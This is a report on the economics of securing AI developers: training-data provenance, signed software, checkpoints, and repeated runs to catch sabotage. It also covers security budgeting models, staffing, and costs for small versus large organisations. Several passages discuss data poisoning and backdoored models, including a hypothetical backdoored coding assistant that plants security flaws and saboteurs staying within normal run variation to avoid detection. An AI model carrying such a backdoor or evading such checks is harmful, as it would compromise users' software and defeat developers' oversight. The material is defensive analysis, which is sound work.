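A developer should record where each batch of training data came from, when it was collected and how it was changed. It can also store a *hash* of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash will almost certainly change. Banerjee and Aarne recommend using storage that nobody can overwrite and requiring more than one person to approve changes to a dataset. If a model generated some of the data, the record should name that model, because a compromised model could pass on its faults.

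These records show whether data has changed since the developer collected it, but not whether it was clean to begin with, so the developer still needs filters. It can test those filters by occasionally adding known bad samples and checking that the filters remove them. If the samples get through, someone may have weakened the filters.

Code needs review by someone who didn't write it and doesn't report to the person who did. The reviewer should pay particular attention to changes in how the program loads data, adjusts weights or reports errors, because a small change in any of these can affect the whole run.

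Colleagues at ByteDance say they found the altered code on an individual machine, so reviewing the main repository would not have been enough. A developer also has to check what its machines run. It can build the approved software once and attach a *digital signature*, which lets each machine confirm that the software came from the approved source and hasn't changed. Machines that fail the check can't join the run. The person who writes the training code should not also control the signing key.

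If an attacker tampers with a package before the developer approves it, the developer will sign the malicious version, so a signature doesn't show that the software is safe. Signing therefore works best together with review and a delay before accepting new packages.

### Checkpoints, repeated runs and outside testers

Frequent checkpoints limit how much work a developer has to repeat, but only if the developer keeps old ones. If it deletes them after three days and discovers corruption after ten, every remaining copy may be damaged. If one checkpoint takes up five terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 90 daily checkpoints would cost $9,000 a month, which is very little compared with the cost of a large cluster.

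The developer should sign each checkpoint and store it where the training team can't change it. This protects against an attacker who replaces the model with a poisoned version. The signature doesn't detect earlier tampering, and the weights change too often during training to be compared with a fixed reference. Banerjee and Aarne suggest also recording the data, settings and random choices used at each step, but they expect a complete record to need too much storage.

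A cheaper check is to repeat a small part of the run. Someone outside the training team picks a past half-hour of training at random, loads the checkpoint from just before it, and repeats the work on separate machines with approved software. If the results differ from the original by more than usual, the team investigates. Because the period is chosen afterwards, a saboteur can't know in advance when to behave well.

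Large training runs don't normally give exactly the same result twice. To detect sabotage, the developer first has to measure the normal variation, and a patient saboteur may be able to stay within it. Banerjee and Aarne want more research into runs that others can reproduce exactly. In the meantime, a run that suddenly becomes harder to reproduce deserves suspicion, since the ByteDance team says the tampered code, among other things, made runs harder to reproduce.

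Repeating a run with the same poisoned data will reproduce the flaws it causes, so people outside the training team should also evaluate the model. They are less likely to explain away a strange result, and a saboteur on the team won't know all their tests. Managers can measure how well these testers detect sabotage by occasionally giving them a small model with a known backdoor.

The testers should fetch the model from the signed store themselves rather than accept a copy from the team, because otherwise they could spend weeks studying the wrong model. Tian's former colleagues allege that an image model he offered them for internal testing was really PixArt, which is publicly available.

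### How often to check

The value of a check depends on how much the developer loses each day that a problem continues. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour per chip, a cluster of 10,000 chips costs $480,000 a day. A hidden slowdown of 5% wastes $24,000 a day, or $720,000 over 30 days. Corruption is much more expensive because the developer has to discard all the work done since it began. If the team finds the corruption after 10 days, it has to repeat $4.8 million of work.

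Suppose the run lasts *N* days, each check costs *k*, and there are *T* days between checks. The chance of tampering during the run is *p*, and each day before discovery costs *D*. If tampering begins at a random time and the next check always finds it, it will continue for *T*/2 days on average. The expected total cost is

*kN*/*T* + *pDT*/2

and it is lowest when

*T* = √(2*kN*/*pD*)

Repeating half an hour of the full cluster's work takes 5,000 chip-hours, so each check costs $10,000. The table shows the result for a 90-day run with a 10% chance of corruption.

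| Days between checks | Cost of checks | Expected loss from corruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900,000 | $24,000 | $924,000 |
| 3 | $300,000 | $72,000 | $372,000 |
| 6 | $150,000 | $144,000 | $294,000 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $240,000 | $330,000 |
| 30 | $30,000 | $720,000 | $750,000 |

The best interval is about six days. If the 5% slowdown were the only danger, the same formula would suggest a check every 27 days. But a developer can detect a slowdown without repeating part of the run, by timing a standard piece of work for perhaps $100. At that price, it should do so about every three days.

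The results depend heavily on *p*, which nobody knows. The same check also finds accidental corruption, so a manager who thinks sabotage is very unlikely may still want frequent checks. If the developer expects one serious fault of any kind during the run, *p* rises to 100% and the best interval between checks falls to about two days.

The checks may also miss corruption. If each one catches it only half the time, tampering continues for an average of 1.5*T* days, and with the original 10% chance the best interval between checks falls from six days to three and a half. The calculation also leaves out lost time, and a ten-day setback may matter more than $4.8 million to a company racing to release a model.

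This calculation doesn't apply to backdoors, because they waste no machine time and a repeated run may not reveal them. The developer should test for them at major stages of training and again before release, when it can still easily withdraw the model.

### Whether sabotage deserves more attention than theft

Theft is probably a more likely threat than sabotage, given the known cases and the incentives of commercial rivals. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage the performance of AI models at current levels of capability, because AI is not yet central to weapons development and there is no urgent race between the United States and China. They expect this to change and think it sensible to prepare early.

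Their case for paying more attention to integrity depends mainly on how bad a successful attack could be. They imagine a backdoored coding assistant that adds subtle security flaws to American software. Its developer discovers the problem after nine months, by which time banks, military contractors and government agencies have used the assistant to write most of their new code. These organisations can no longer tell which code is safe. The attack therefore harms the developer's customers as well, whereas a company whose weights are stolen still has a model its customers can trust.

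The scenario is invented, and the attackers would have to complete several difficult steps: get into the company, learn how its filters work, poison the data and escape detection in testing. The experiment with 250 documents makes one of these steps look easier but provides little evidence about the others. It would be a mistake for a developer to neglect protecting its weights in order to prepare for this attack.

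For most developers, several defences are worth adopting even if sabotage is rare. Signed software, independent review and reliable logs also make theft harder, while checkpoints and repeated runs recover their cost partly by catching accidents. The case for expensive work on hidden backdoors is strongest for companies whose models write software for many others or serve armed forces, because a single altered model could do the most harm there.

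## Deciding how much to spend, and on what expertise

A developer can work out how often to check a training run because it knows roughly what an hour on its cluster costs. Setting a whole security budget is harder because the developer has to guess how likely a theft is, how much it would lose in one, and how much another million dollars would reduce the risk.

### What security costs

Specialist staff are the most obvious expense, and the developer has to pay them every year. Equipment and buildings come next. Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It is also replacing some outside software with its own, so its engineers will have to maintain programs that outsiders used to maintain. Smaller expenses include sweeps of the company's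 offices with advanced equipment for finding hidden devices, which NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes.

Outside testing can be cheap. OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500 for reporting a serious flaw, which is less than many specialists earn in a month. But a developer can't rely on reward hunters to examine the system it is most worried about. RAND's SL3 calls for an elite team that studies the design and code, which means paying scarce specialists for weeks or months. Testing also creates repair work. Anthropic has repaired over 18,000 flaws in its own systems, according to Mathur's summary of an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

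Lost research time may cost more than all of this. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards for model weights and its alignment work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him calling such delays "costly". The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the share-sale filing Anthropic published in October also mentions a delay of more than a month in a new model's initial training, which the company used to improve its protection against theft. These may be the same delay.

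A delay can cost more than salaries, as a rough calculation shows. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a late model reduced revenue by an assumed 5% for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $390 million in sales. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, 150 engineers would cost about $19 million for three months. Anthropic would lose less in profit than in sales, because serving customers is expensive, and part of the delay was for alignment rather than security.

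### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

Both companies have moved engineers from product work to security. OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August 2026, a proportion Brockman has confirmed publicly. According to one of NDTV's unnamed sources, they went to an initiative led by Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development. Outsiders can't calculate the cost because they don't know how many production engineers OpenAI has.

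In April 2026 Anthropic's security team decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and the company redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. In November the company said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

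Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, so 150 engineers would be just under 3% of the company. The share in April was probably higher, because the company has been growing fast. This percentage isn't comparable with OpenAI's quarter, which is a share of one group of engineers. Temporary transfers are also a poor guide to a permanent budget. The transferred engineers can clear a backlog of old permissions and badly configured servers, but someone has to keep the systems in order after they return to their products.

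Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, of which $7.33 billion went on computing, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The remaining $5.32 billion covered everything else, including staff, offices and security (apart from any computing that security used), so it is far too large to be a useful estimate of security spending. The draft filing did not disclose spending on safety research either, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic has said that 6% of its computing for AI research and development went to safety in a sample week in July, but safety research mostly concerns how models behave rather than how to prevent their theft.

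None of these figures gives the price of reaching SL4 or SL5. A developer can get quotes for isolated rooms and special hardware, but the effect on research is much harder to price. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. If a third of that supported research, and SL4's restrictions made the research 5% less productive, the company would waste about $300 million of computing a year at that rate, on top of what it spent on the security measures themselves.

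### Which experts a developer needs

A developer can spend heavily on security and still lack anyone who would notice a particular attack. The table shows who is best placed to deal with each threat.

| Threat | Main expertise | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins and stolen accounts | Cloud and identity engineers | Removing unneeded permissions, separating networks, replacing exposed keys |
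| Sabotage and data poisoning | Machine-learning engineers who know training systems | Reviewing training code, repeating parts of a run, testing for backdoors |
| Suspected theft by an employee | Investigators, with lawyers and HR | Preserving records, looking for innocent explanations, interviewing people |
| Planted or coerced insiders | Counter-intelligence staff | Recognising approaches, advising on vetting, helping staff under pressure |
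| Hidden microphones and cameras | Technical surveillance specialists | Sweeping rooms, checking equipment and cables |

Most of the results Anthropic reports from its April push belong in the first row. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, set its clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. Product engineers can learn to do much of this because they already know the company's systems, but they are less likely to notice that a friendly consultant is trying to recruit a colleague.

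It is hard to investigate a faulty training run without machine-learning engineers. A cloud engineer can see that someone changed a file, but may not understand that the change makes the model learn in the wrong direction. At ByteDance, people working on the affected models reportedly found the tampering while investigating a fault. A developer probably doesn't need a large separate team for these investigations, but it needs a few people who understand training and don't report to the run's managers.

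Investigators and counter-intelligence officers both deal with insiders, but they need different skills. Investigators work out what happened after an event such as an unexplained download, while counter-intelligence officers try to anticipate who would want to recruit an employee, and how. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for job applicants hosted outside its own website, describes a single incident response and intelligence team that covers both external attacks and insider threats. The "internal risk" recruits from the intelligence services, whom Constantin describes, suggest that Anthropic also wants counter-intelligence skills.

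### Shortages and pay

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from ISC2, which certifies security professionals. In 2024 it estimated that the world had about 5.5 million security workers and needed 4.8 million more. The 4.8 million is based on how many people organisations thought they needed, not how many jobs they had advertised or could afford to fill. ISC2 also earns money from exams and training. Its 2025 survey left out the estimate and focused on skills. Respondents most often said their teams needed skills in AI, followed by cloud security.

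US information security analysts earned a median of $124,910 a year in May 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau expects the number of these jobs to grow by 29% between 2024 and 2034, much faster than employment as a whole. These figures include analysts at banks, hospitals and government contractors as well as technology companies, so they are little help in estimating the salary of an engineer who can debug a training run on 10,000 chips.

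Engineers who can both build models and protect them are expensive, partly because they could be building models instead. Anthropic's yearly revenue is more than $6.6 million per employee, by thezvi's estimate, so it can outbid most organisations for them. Its managers still have to decide whether a scarce engineer should improve the next model or protect it, and more money doesn't quickly produce more people who can do both.

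Former intelligence officers are scarce because few employers apart from governments train them. A government that loses experienced officers to AI companies may also have fewer people to investigate the foreign services that threaten those companies. A developer can avoid some of the competition for specialists by using them part-time. It may need investigators only when there is an incident, and a counter-intelligence adviser can train recruiters and managers without joining the staff. Managing accounts and permissions is continuous work, so it makes more sense to employ permanent staff for it.

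### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard model of security spending comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which compares the cost of protection with the loss it prevents. The company first estimates *L*, the money it would lose in a breach, and *v*, the chance of a breach if it spends nothing more on security. Its expected loss is then *vL*.

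Next, the company estimates how spending reduces the chance of a breach. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps, but by less than the one before, because the company starts with the most useful measures. One simple formula with this property gives the chance of a breach after spending *z* as

*v*/(*az* + 1)

where *a* describes how effective the spending is. If *z* is in millions of dollars and *a* is 1, the first million halves the chance of a breach. The second million reduces it only from a half to a third of its original level.

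Finally, the company adds its spending to the loss it still expects:

*z* + *vL*/(*az* + 1)

This total is lowest when the last dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best amount to spend:

*z* = (√(*avL*) − 1)/*a*

Suppose a breach would cost $50 million and has a 20% chance of happening. The expected loss is $10 million, and the best amount to spend is √10 − 1, or about $2.2 million. If attacks become cheaper, attackers who expected to lose money now expect to gain. If that raises the chance of a breach to 40%, the best amount to spend rises to about $3.5 million.

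| Spending | Chance of breach, starting at 20% | Total expected cost | Chance of breach, starting at 40% | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $10.0m | 40% | $20.0m |
| $1m | 10% | $6.0m | 20% | $11.0m |
| $2.2m | 6.3% | **$5.3m** | 12.6% | $8.5m |
| $3.5m | 4.5% | $5.7m | 8.9% | **$7.9m** |
| $9m | 2% | $10.0m | 4% | $11.0m |

When attacks become cheaper, the company spends 60% more on security, yet its remaining chance of a breach rises from 6.3% to 8.9%. It could bring the chance back to 6.3% by spending $5.3 million, but its total expected cost would be about $8.5 million, half a million more than the minimum. A manager who follows the model therefore accepts a higher chance of a breach when attacks become cheaper. This might alarm a board that expects a larger security budget to make the company safer.

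AI may also make defence more effective. If each dollar of protection becomes twice as effective, so that *a* rises to 2 while *v* is 40%, the best spend is about $2.7 million and the remaining chance returns to 6.3%. In this formula, the remaining chance at the best spend is √(*v*/*aL*), so doubling the effectiveness of defence exactly offsets doubling the initial danger.

Nobody knows *a* for a real AI developer, but a mistake about it affects the budget less than a mistake about the loss. With the original 20% chance, the best spend is $2.5 million if *a* is 0.5 and $1.7 million if it is 2. If a breach would cost $500 million instead of $50 million, the best spend rises to $9 million. A developer with limited time for this exercise should therefore use most of it to estimate what its assets are worth, including how much of its lead over rivals a thief could remove.

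The model also assumes that attackers don't react to defences, but they may move to whatever the company has protected least. And the model treats a 10% chance of losing $50 million as no worse than a certain loss of $5 million, although the larger loss could bankrupt some companies. Those companies have good reason to spend more than the formula suggests.

### The 37% ceiling

For two broad families of breach formula, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In the example with an expected loss of $10 million, that ceiling is $3.7 million. The formula used here has a lower ceiling of 25%, and the two best spends are 22% and 17% of the expected loss.

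The 37% figure is a maximum, so a company that spends 37% every time will nearly always spend too much, according to the model. It is also a percentage of the expected loss, not of the asset's value or the company's revenue. A company that spent 37% of the $50 million asset's value would spend $18.5 million to prevent an expected loss of $10 million.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling applies to every reasonable breach formula, and two researchers showed in 2006 that it doesn't. Jan Willemson constructed a formula that satisfies their original assumptions and justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed the assumptions slightly, the best spend could come arbitrarily close to 100%. Kjell Hausken found that the ceiling also fails when protection does little until spending passes a certain point and then becomes much more effective.

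These counterexamples matter for the higher security levels. Suppose a developer can cut its chance of a breach from 20% to 2% only by building a $6 million isolated facility, and a partly built one gives no protection. With $50 million at risk, the facility reduces the expected loss from $10 million to $1 million. That $9 million reduction exceeds the facility's cost, so the developer should build it, even though it costs 60% of the original expected loss. SL4's isolated storage and hardware limits probably work more like this facility than like a series of small improvements. The 37% rule is therefore more useful for judging whether a company overspends on ordinary upgrades than for deciding whether it should attempt SL4.

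### Harm to others and the case for public money

A company that follows the Gordon-Loeb model counts only its own losses. If thieves use a stolen AI model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues concluded that private firms will spend too little on security when a breach also harms others.

Suppose the theft that costs the developer $50 million would cost everyone else another $450 million. With a 20% chance of theft, the best security budget for society as a whole is $9 million, but the developer's own best budget is still $2.2 million. Spending the extra $6.8 million would cut everyone else's expected losses by $19.5 million. It would cut the developer's by only about $2.2 million, so the developer would be about $4.7 million worse off if it paid for the extra protection.

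A government could pay the $4.7 million. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in measures that "individual companies cannot justify commercially", and the leaders they consulted ranked public-private partnerships as the sixth most important priority for AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that the company could gain from the recommendations. RAND told its independent reviewers about this interest before they assessed the paper. The economic argument does not depend on who makes it, but the interest is a reason to look carefully at which projects would receive the money.

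Taxpayers may reasonably object to subsidising some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. A law could require it to spend the extra $6.8 million, or courts could make it compensate the victims of a theft. Compensation works less well for the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and victims may never find out whose model the attackers used. A legal requirement avoids both problems but needs officials who can tell whether the company has complied.

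Public money is easier to justify for things that no company can buy, such as intelligence about foreign services and research that every developer can use. Gekker and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights among the ten most important projects, and one design could protect many companies. A government should avoid paying for protection that a developer would have bought anyway. If it pays for the first $2.2 million in the example, the developer can withdraw its own money, leaving security no better than before.

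### Which measures reduce losses

Much of the evidence on which security measures work comes from companies that sell them. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, publishes the most widely quoted studies of what insider incidents cost. DTEX, which sells software for detecting insider risk, paid for the 2025 study. That study put the average annual cost at $17.4 million per organisation and the average time to contain an incident at 81 days. Organisations that took more than 91 days had average costs of $18.7 million, compared with $10.6 million for those that took less than 31.

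Slow detection may not explain all of the $8.1 million difference, because serious incidents also take longer to contain. A year of hidden copying is harder to deal with than one file sent to the wrong address. Organisations reported the costs themselves, and most of the incidents involve carelessness, so the study is weak evidence of what an AI developer would save by buying software to catch a deliberate thief. Ponemon's work for IBM has a similar weakness. In 2025 it found that data breaches cost $1.9 million less on average at organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security. IBM sells these tools, and organisations that can afford them may also have better staff.

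Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher, reached a much lower estimate in 2016. Using a database of about 12,000 incidents, he found that a typical one cost less than $200,000, about as much as the company's annual IT security budget. His figure is for a single incident, while Ponemon's covers a year at an organisation that has had insider trouble. But his work shows the risk of basing a budget on an average, which a few enormous losses can pull up. The theft of a frontier model's weights would be one of those rare losses for an AI developer, and neither source contains enough such cases to estimate its cost.

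There is better evidence for some individual measures. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft compared accounts with and without multifactor login, which requires a second proof of identity, and estimated that it cuts the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. Microsoft sells login services, but its researchers measured what happened to real accounts instead of asking managers for their impressions. Multifactor login does almost nothing to stop employees from misusing their own accounts.

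In 2023, Marsh McLennan, a broker that sells cyber insurance, compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that removed unneeded functions from their systems and tightened the default settings were less than a fifth as likely to have an incident as those that didn't. Companies that tightly controlled powerful accounts also had far fewer incidents. The comparison doesn't prove that these measures prevented incidents, because companies that adopt them may also be more careful in other ways. Still, both measures are cheap compared with a new building, and tight control of powerful accounts also limits what an insider can reach.

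Training has done worse in careful tests. In a study published in 2025, researchers at the University of California, San Diego sent fake phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of the university's health system over eight months, and gave some of them training when they clicked. Trained staff failed only about 1.7 percentage points less often than the others. Recognising a foreign agent at a playground is a different task, so OpenAI's training may still work, but the result suggests that a developer should test whether its training changes what people do before spending much more on it.

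Experts can rank measures that nobody has tested, as they did for Gekker and colleagues. They judged confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware to be among the most important projects, but the six they considered most cost-effective were cheaper and included shared guidance, standards for red teams and incident response plans. Systems for sharing information about attacks ranked high on both lists. Irregular sells red-team testing, so the ranking of red-team standards should be treated with some caution. The experts were also ranking priorities for the whole field, and a single company may gain little from writing guidance that everyone else can use.

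A developer can collect some evidence of its own by staging the same kinds of theft before and after it spends money on security. This is more informative than counting repairs. Anthropic's total of 18,000 doesn't measure how much harder theft became, because one remaining flaw could matter more than thousands of trivial ones. If testers succeed in 20 of 40 attempts before the developer spends $1 million and in 10 of 40 afterwards, the spending has halved their success rate, which corresponds to a value of 1 for *a* in the Gordon-Loeb formula. With only 40 attempts each time, the true effect could be considerably larger or smaller. But even a rough measurement from the developer's own systems is a better basis for next year's budget than a vendor's average for other industries.

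## How the cost of protection falls on large and small organisations

Many security measures cost about the same for a developer with 50 employees as for one with 5,000. A small organisation has less revenue and fewer people to spread these *fixed costs* over. For example, a developer that wants someone to watch its security alerts day and night needs five people, because a week has 168 hours and one person covers about 34 of them after holidays, illness and training. At $200,000 each, they cost $1 million a year. That is $20,000 per employee in the 50-person company, where these five would be a tenth of the staff, and $200 per employee in the 5,000-person company.

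A large company has more systems to watch and may need several posts, but even ten would cost it only $2,000 per employee. Its cost per employee would match the small company's only at 100 posts, which would take 500 people to staff.

Some costs rise with the number of staff, such as those of background checks, secure laptops and training. But a red team has to study the training code no matter how few people wrote it, and a shielded meeting room costs a small organisation as much as a large one.

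Some measures also need a minimum number of people. Multi-party approval requires at least two people, and code review requires someone who doesn't report to the author. In a six-person university group, one researcher may write the training code, approve it and hold the signing key. To separate those jobs, the group would have to hire someone it doesn't otherwise need.

### What surveys show about size

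The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 804 executives and specialists in 92 countries, conducted from August to October 2025. Among small organisations (annual revenue below $250 million), 46% named a lack of security skills as one of their greatest challenges, compared with 29% of large organisations (above $5.5 billion). Small organisations were also twice as likely to rate their own resilience as insufficient. These are respondents' opinions of their own employers, and the small group includes companies much bigger than most start-ups.

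The Forum also reports that 63% of chief executives at insufficiently resilient organisations blamed a lack of funds. Every percentage published for this group corresponds to a multiple of one-sixteenth, which suggests that it had only about 16 members. The figure may therefore be only weak evidence that money is the problem.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has a better sample. It covers 2,112 randomly selected businesses, surveyed between August and December 2025. Only 155 of them were large, so the figures for large businesses are less precise.

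| In the past year, or at the time of the survey | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed a breach or attack | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |
| Trained staff in security | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Had a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Used an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Reviewed the risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |

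Large businesses reported more breaches, but they also have more people looking for breaches. The survey covers only incidents that businesses noticed and were willing to report.

Money doesn't fully explain the other differences. A written policy and multifactor login both take time but little money, yet only 43% of micro businesses require multifactor login, compared with 90% of large ones. The scarcest resource for the smallest businesses may be the attention of someone who knows what to do. Very few micro businesses had anyone in an IT job looking after security, and the person responsible was often the owner or chief executive.

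Money still matters for larger purchases. A manager at a small health and social care company told the interviewers that it couldn't simply find £18,000 for new computer systems.

The survey is a poor guide to what an AI developer could lose. Most of the incidents were phishing emails, and the typical business reported that its worst one cost nothing. Even among the costliest 5%, losses started at £4,000 for businesses with fewer than 50 staff and £10,000 for larger ones.

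### What the Pentagon expects contractors to pay

The US government has published unusually detailed estimates of what it costs companies of different sizes to meet the same standard, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The programme covers companies that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information. It has three levels, which are separate from RAND's. Level 1 has 15 requirements, Level 2 has 110, and Level 3 adds 24 more for the few contractors that need protection against the most capable attackers. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards* cites an official estimate that the rules will affect more than 337,000 companies, nearly 230,000 of them small.

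The US Department of Defense (2024) itemised the costs for small contractors, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reveals updated cost estimates for CMMC implementation* gives the earlier, proposed figures for larger ones. The last two columns of the table show the totals divided by 50 and 5,000 employees. These sizes are illustrative, and the department did not base its estimates on them.

| Requirement | Small contractor | Larger contractor | Per employee, 50 staff | Per employee, 5,000 staff |
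|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, one year | $5,977 | about $4,000 | $120 | $0.80 |
| Level 2 outside certification, three years | $104,670 | about $118,000 | $2,093 | $24 |
| Level 3 engineering, three years | $4.2 million | $33.4 million | $83,400 | $6,680 |

At Level 1 the small contractor pays more in total than the large one. The department assumes that larger contractors already employ security staff, while small ones hire a consultant at $260 an hour. At Level 2 the totals are nearly equal, so the cost per employee is almost 90 times as high for the small contractor.

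The assessors' fee is only $31,234 of the Level 2 cost. Most of the rest pays for the company's preparation and participation, including about 126 hours of a director's time. Losing those hours would matter little to a 5,000-person company, but in a start-up the director may also be running the research.

By contrast, the Level 3 estimate rises eightfold with company size, because it includes hardware, software and maintenance, and the department assumes that small companies have simpler systems. Engineering is therefore only partly a fixed cost, unlike proving compliance, which is almost entirely fixed.

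The estimates for Levels 1 and 2 leave out the cost of the security measures themselves. The department reasons that its contracts have required these measures for years, so companies should already have paid for them. But its inspector general had found that contractors didn't consistently implement them. A company with none of the measures in place would pay considerably more than the table shows.

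### Where small organisations have it easier

A small organisation has fewer people who might betray it. If one employee in 1,000 is malicious, a 50-person company has about a 5% chance of employing at least one such person, while a 5,000-person company is almost certain to. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest employees would usually flag one or none at the smaller company and about 50 at the larger one. Managers at a small company who know everyone may also notice when someone is in trouble.

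But this advantage makes the fixed cost look worse. The $1 million monitoring post would guard against an average of five malicious employees in the large company and 0.05 in the small one, so the small company would pay 100 times as much per malicious employee.

A malicious employee can also do more damage in a small company if everyone can open everything. Dividing up access helps less there, because each person does several jobs. A large company is more likely to have a malicious employee, but it can limit what that person takes by dividing up access well.

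Simpler systems are a more dependable advantage. A start-up with one code repository and one cloud account can list in an afternoon who has access to what. In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, recommended starting with such a list. He also said that some of the smaller companies he had advised hadn't thought about insiders at all, while Google and Microsoft had run counter-espionage programmes for years. The Ding case has since made the risk better known, and small companies could begin to address it without a large budget.

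Many small developers also have less worth stealing, which is a good reason to spend less. The Gordon-Loeb model supports this because it bases the budget on expected losses. But headcount is a bad guide to value in AI. Suppose two companies each have 50 employees. One has adapted a public model to read medical scans, and its changes are worth $2 million. The other has spent $140 million training its own model. Each year, the $1 million post would cost the first company half the value of its main asset, but would cost the second less than 1% of what it spent on its model, so only the first has a good argument that it can't afford the post.

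### Suppliers with a way in

A small organisation with few secrets of its own may still have access to a larger organisation's secrets. Data-labelling contractors used this kind of access to misuse Anthropic's models, and attackers used it to reach LiteLLM through a security scanner. A university group with early access to a model for safety tests could also give attackers a way in, especially if students and visitors share its accounts.

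According to World Economic Forum figures reported by IT-Online, 65% of large companies name suppliers and other third parties as their greatest barrier to resilience, up from 54% a year earlier. In the British sample, however, only 48% of large businesses reviewed the risks from their direct suppliers. A supplier's answers to a questionnaire don't show how it would handle a real break-in, but the World Economic Forum found that only 27% of organisations practised for an incident or planned recovery with their partners, while 66% assessed how mature their suppliers' security was.

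A supplier often has too little reason to pay for better security. Suppose a break-in at a ten-person data contractor would cost the contractor $200,000 and its customer, an AI developer, $50 million. For $100,000, the contractor could cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 5% to 2%. That would reduce its own expected yearly loss by only $6,000, but the developer's by $1.5 million. The contractor will refuse unless the developer insists, and if the contract is small it may prefer to lose the work. The developer would do better to pay the $100,000 itself.

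Some suppliers already get help of this kind. In a poll of experts at a Forum event, 34% said their organisations gave smaller partners formal support such as training or services. People who attend such events probably work for organisations that give more support than most.

The developer can also reduce the risk from a supplier by giving it less access. Data workers can label text inside the developer's own system, without downloading it, and a university group can test a model through an interface that doesn't expose the weights. This moves the cost of protection to the developer, which can spread it most widely. It also puts the university's researchers under the developer's surveillance, which may be a problem if their job is to criticise the model.

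### Who gets the best defensive AI

AI companies give their strongest hacking models to selected organisations first. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let chosen partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their software. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and organisations that maintain widely used open-source programs. In September OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

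There is a reasonable case for giving the largest companies access first. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who uses its products can install the update, whereas a start-up that fixes its own code protects only itself and its customers. Wider access would also give attackers more accounts to steal or rent.

Small organisations benefit only if they install the repairs. In the British survey, just 34% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the update fixed, and AI makes that comparison quicker. A company that updates slowly could therefore end up worse off when a big partner finds a flaw. The selected partners can also examine their own private code, while no one will examine a start-up's private code for it.

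Large companies' head start may be short. Hacktron succeeded with a newly released public model after an older restricted one had failed, and Jaiswal roughly guessed that open-weight models were only about four months behind restricted ones. Attackers can do a lot of harm in four months, but large companies wouldn't keep the advantage permanently.

Cheap general models may help small organisations more than the restricted models hurt them, because the price of having a model read code depends on the amount of code, with almost no fixed cost. At a rate of $300 for a ten-million-line repository, a start-up could have a model read its 200,000 lines once for $6, or 100 times for $600.

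AI could also reduce the number of people needed for monitoring. OpenAI says AI already handles the first review of nearly all its alerts. If similar tools let two people do the work of five, the 50-person company would save $12,000 per employee and the 5,000-person company $120. The small company would still need two people who can tell a real intrusion from a false alarm and are willing to be on call at night.

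So far, large organisations seem to be benefiting more from AI security tools. The Forum found that companies with higher revenue used them more. Across companies of all sizes, 54% of respondents said a lack of knowledge and skills was an obstacle to using them. A model can give a start-up a list of 300 possible flaws for a few dollars, but someone has to decide which ones matter and repair them without breaking the product.

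### Sharing the cost

A small developer can avoid some fixed costs by sharing them, usually by relying on someone else.

| Remedy | Who pays | New dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | All its customers, through their bills | An outage or break-in at the provider affects them all |
| Shared monitoring | The companies that share it | An outsider has access to each company's systems |
| Insurance | Policyholders, through premiums | The insurer decides what it covers |
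| Government help | Taxpayers | Officials decide whom to help and may learn secrets |
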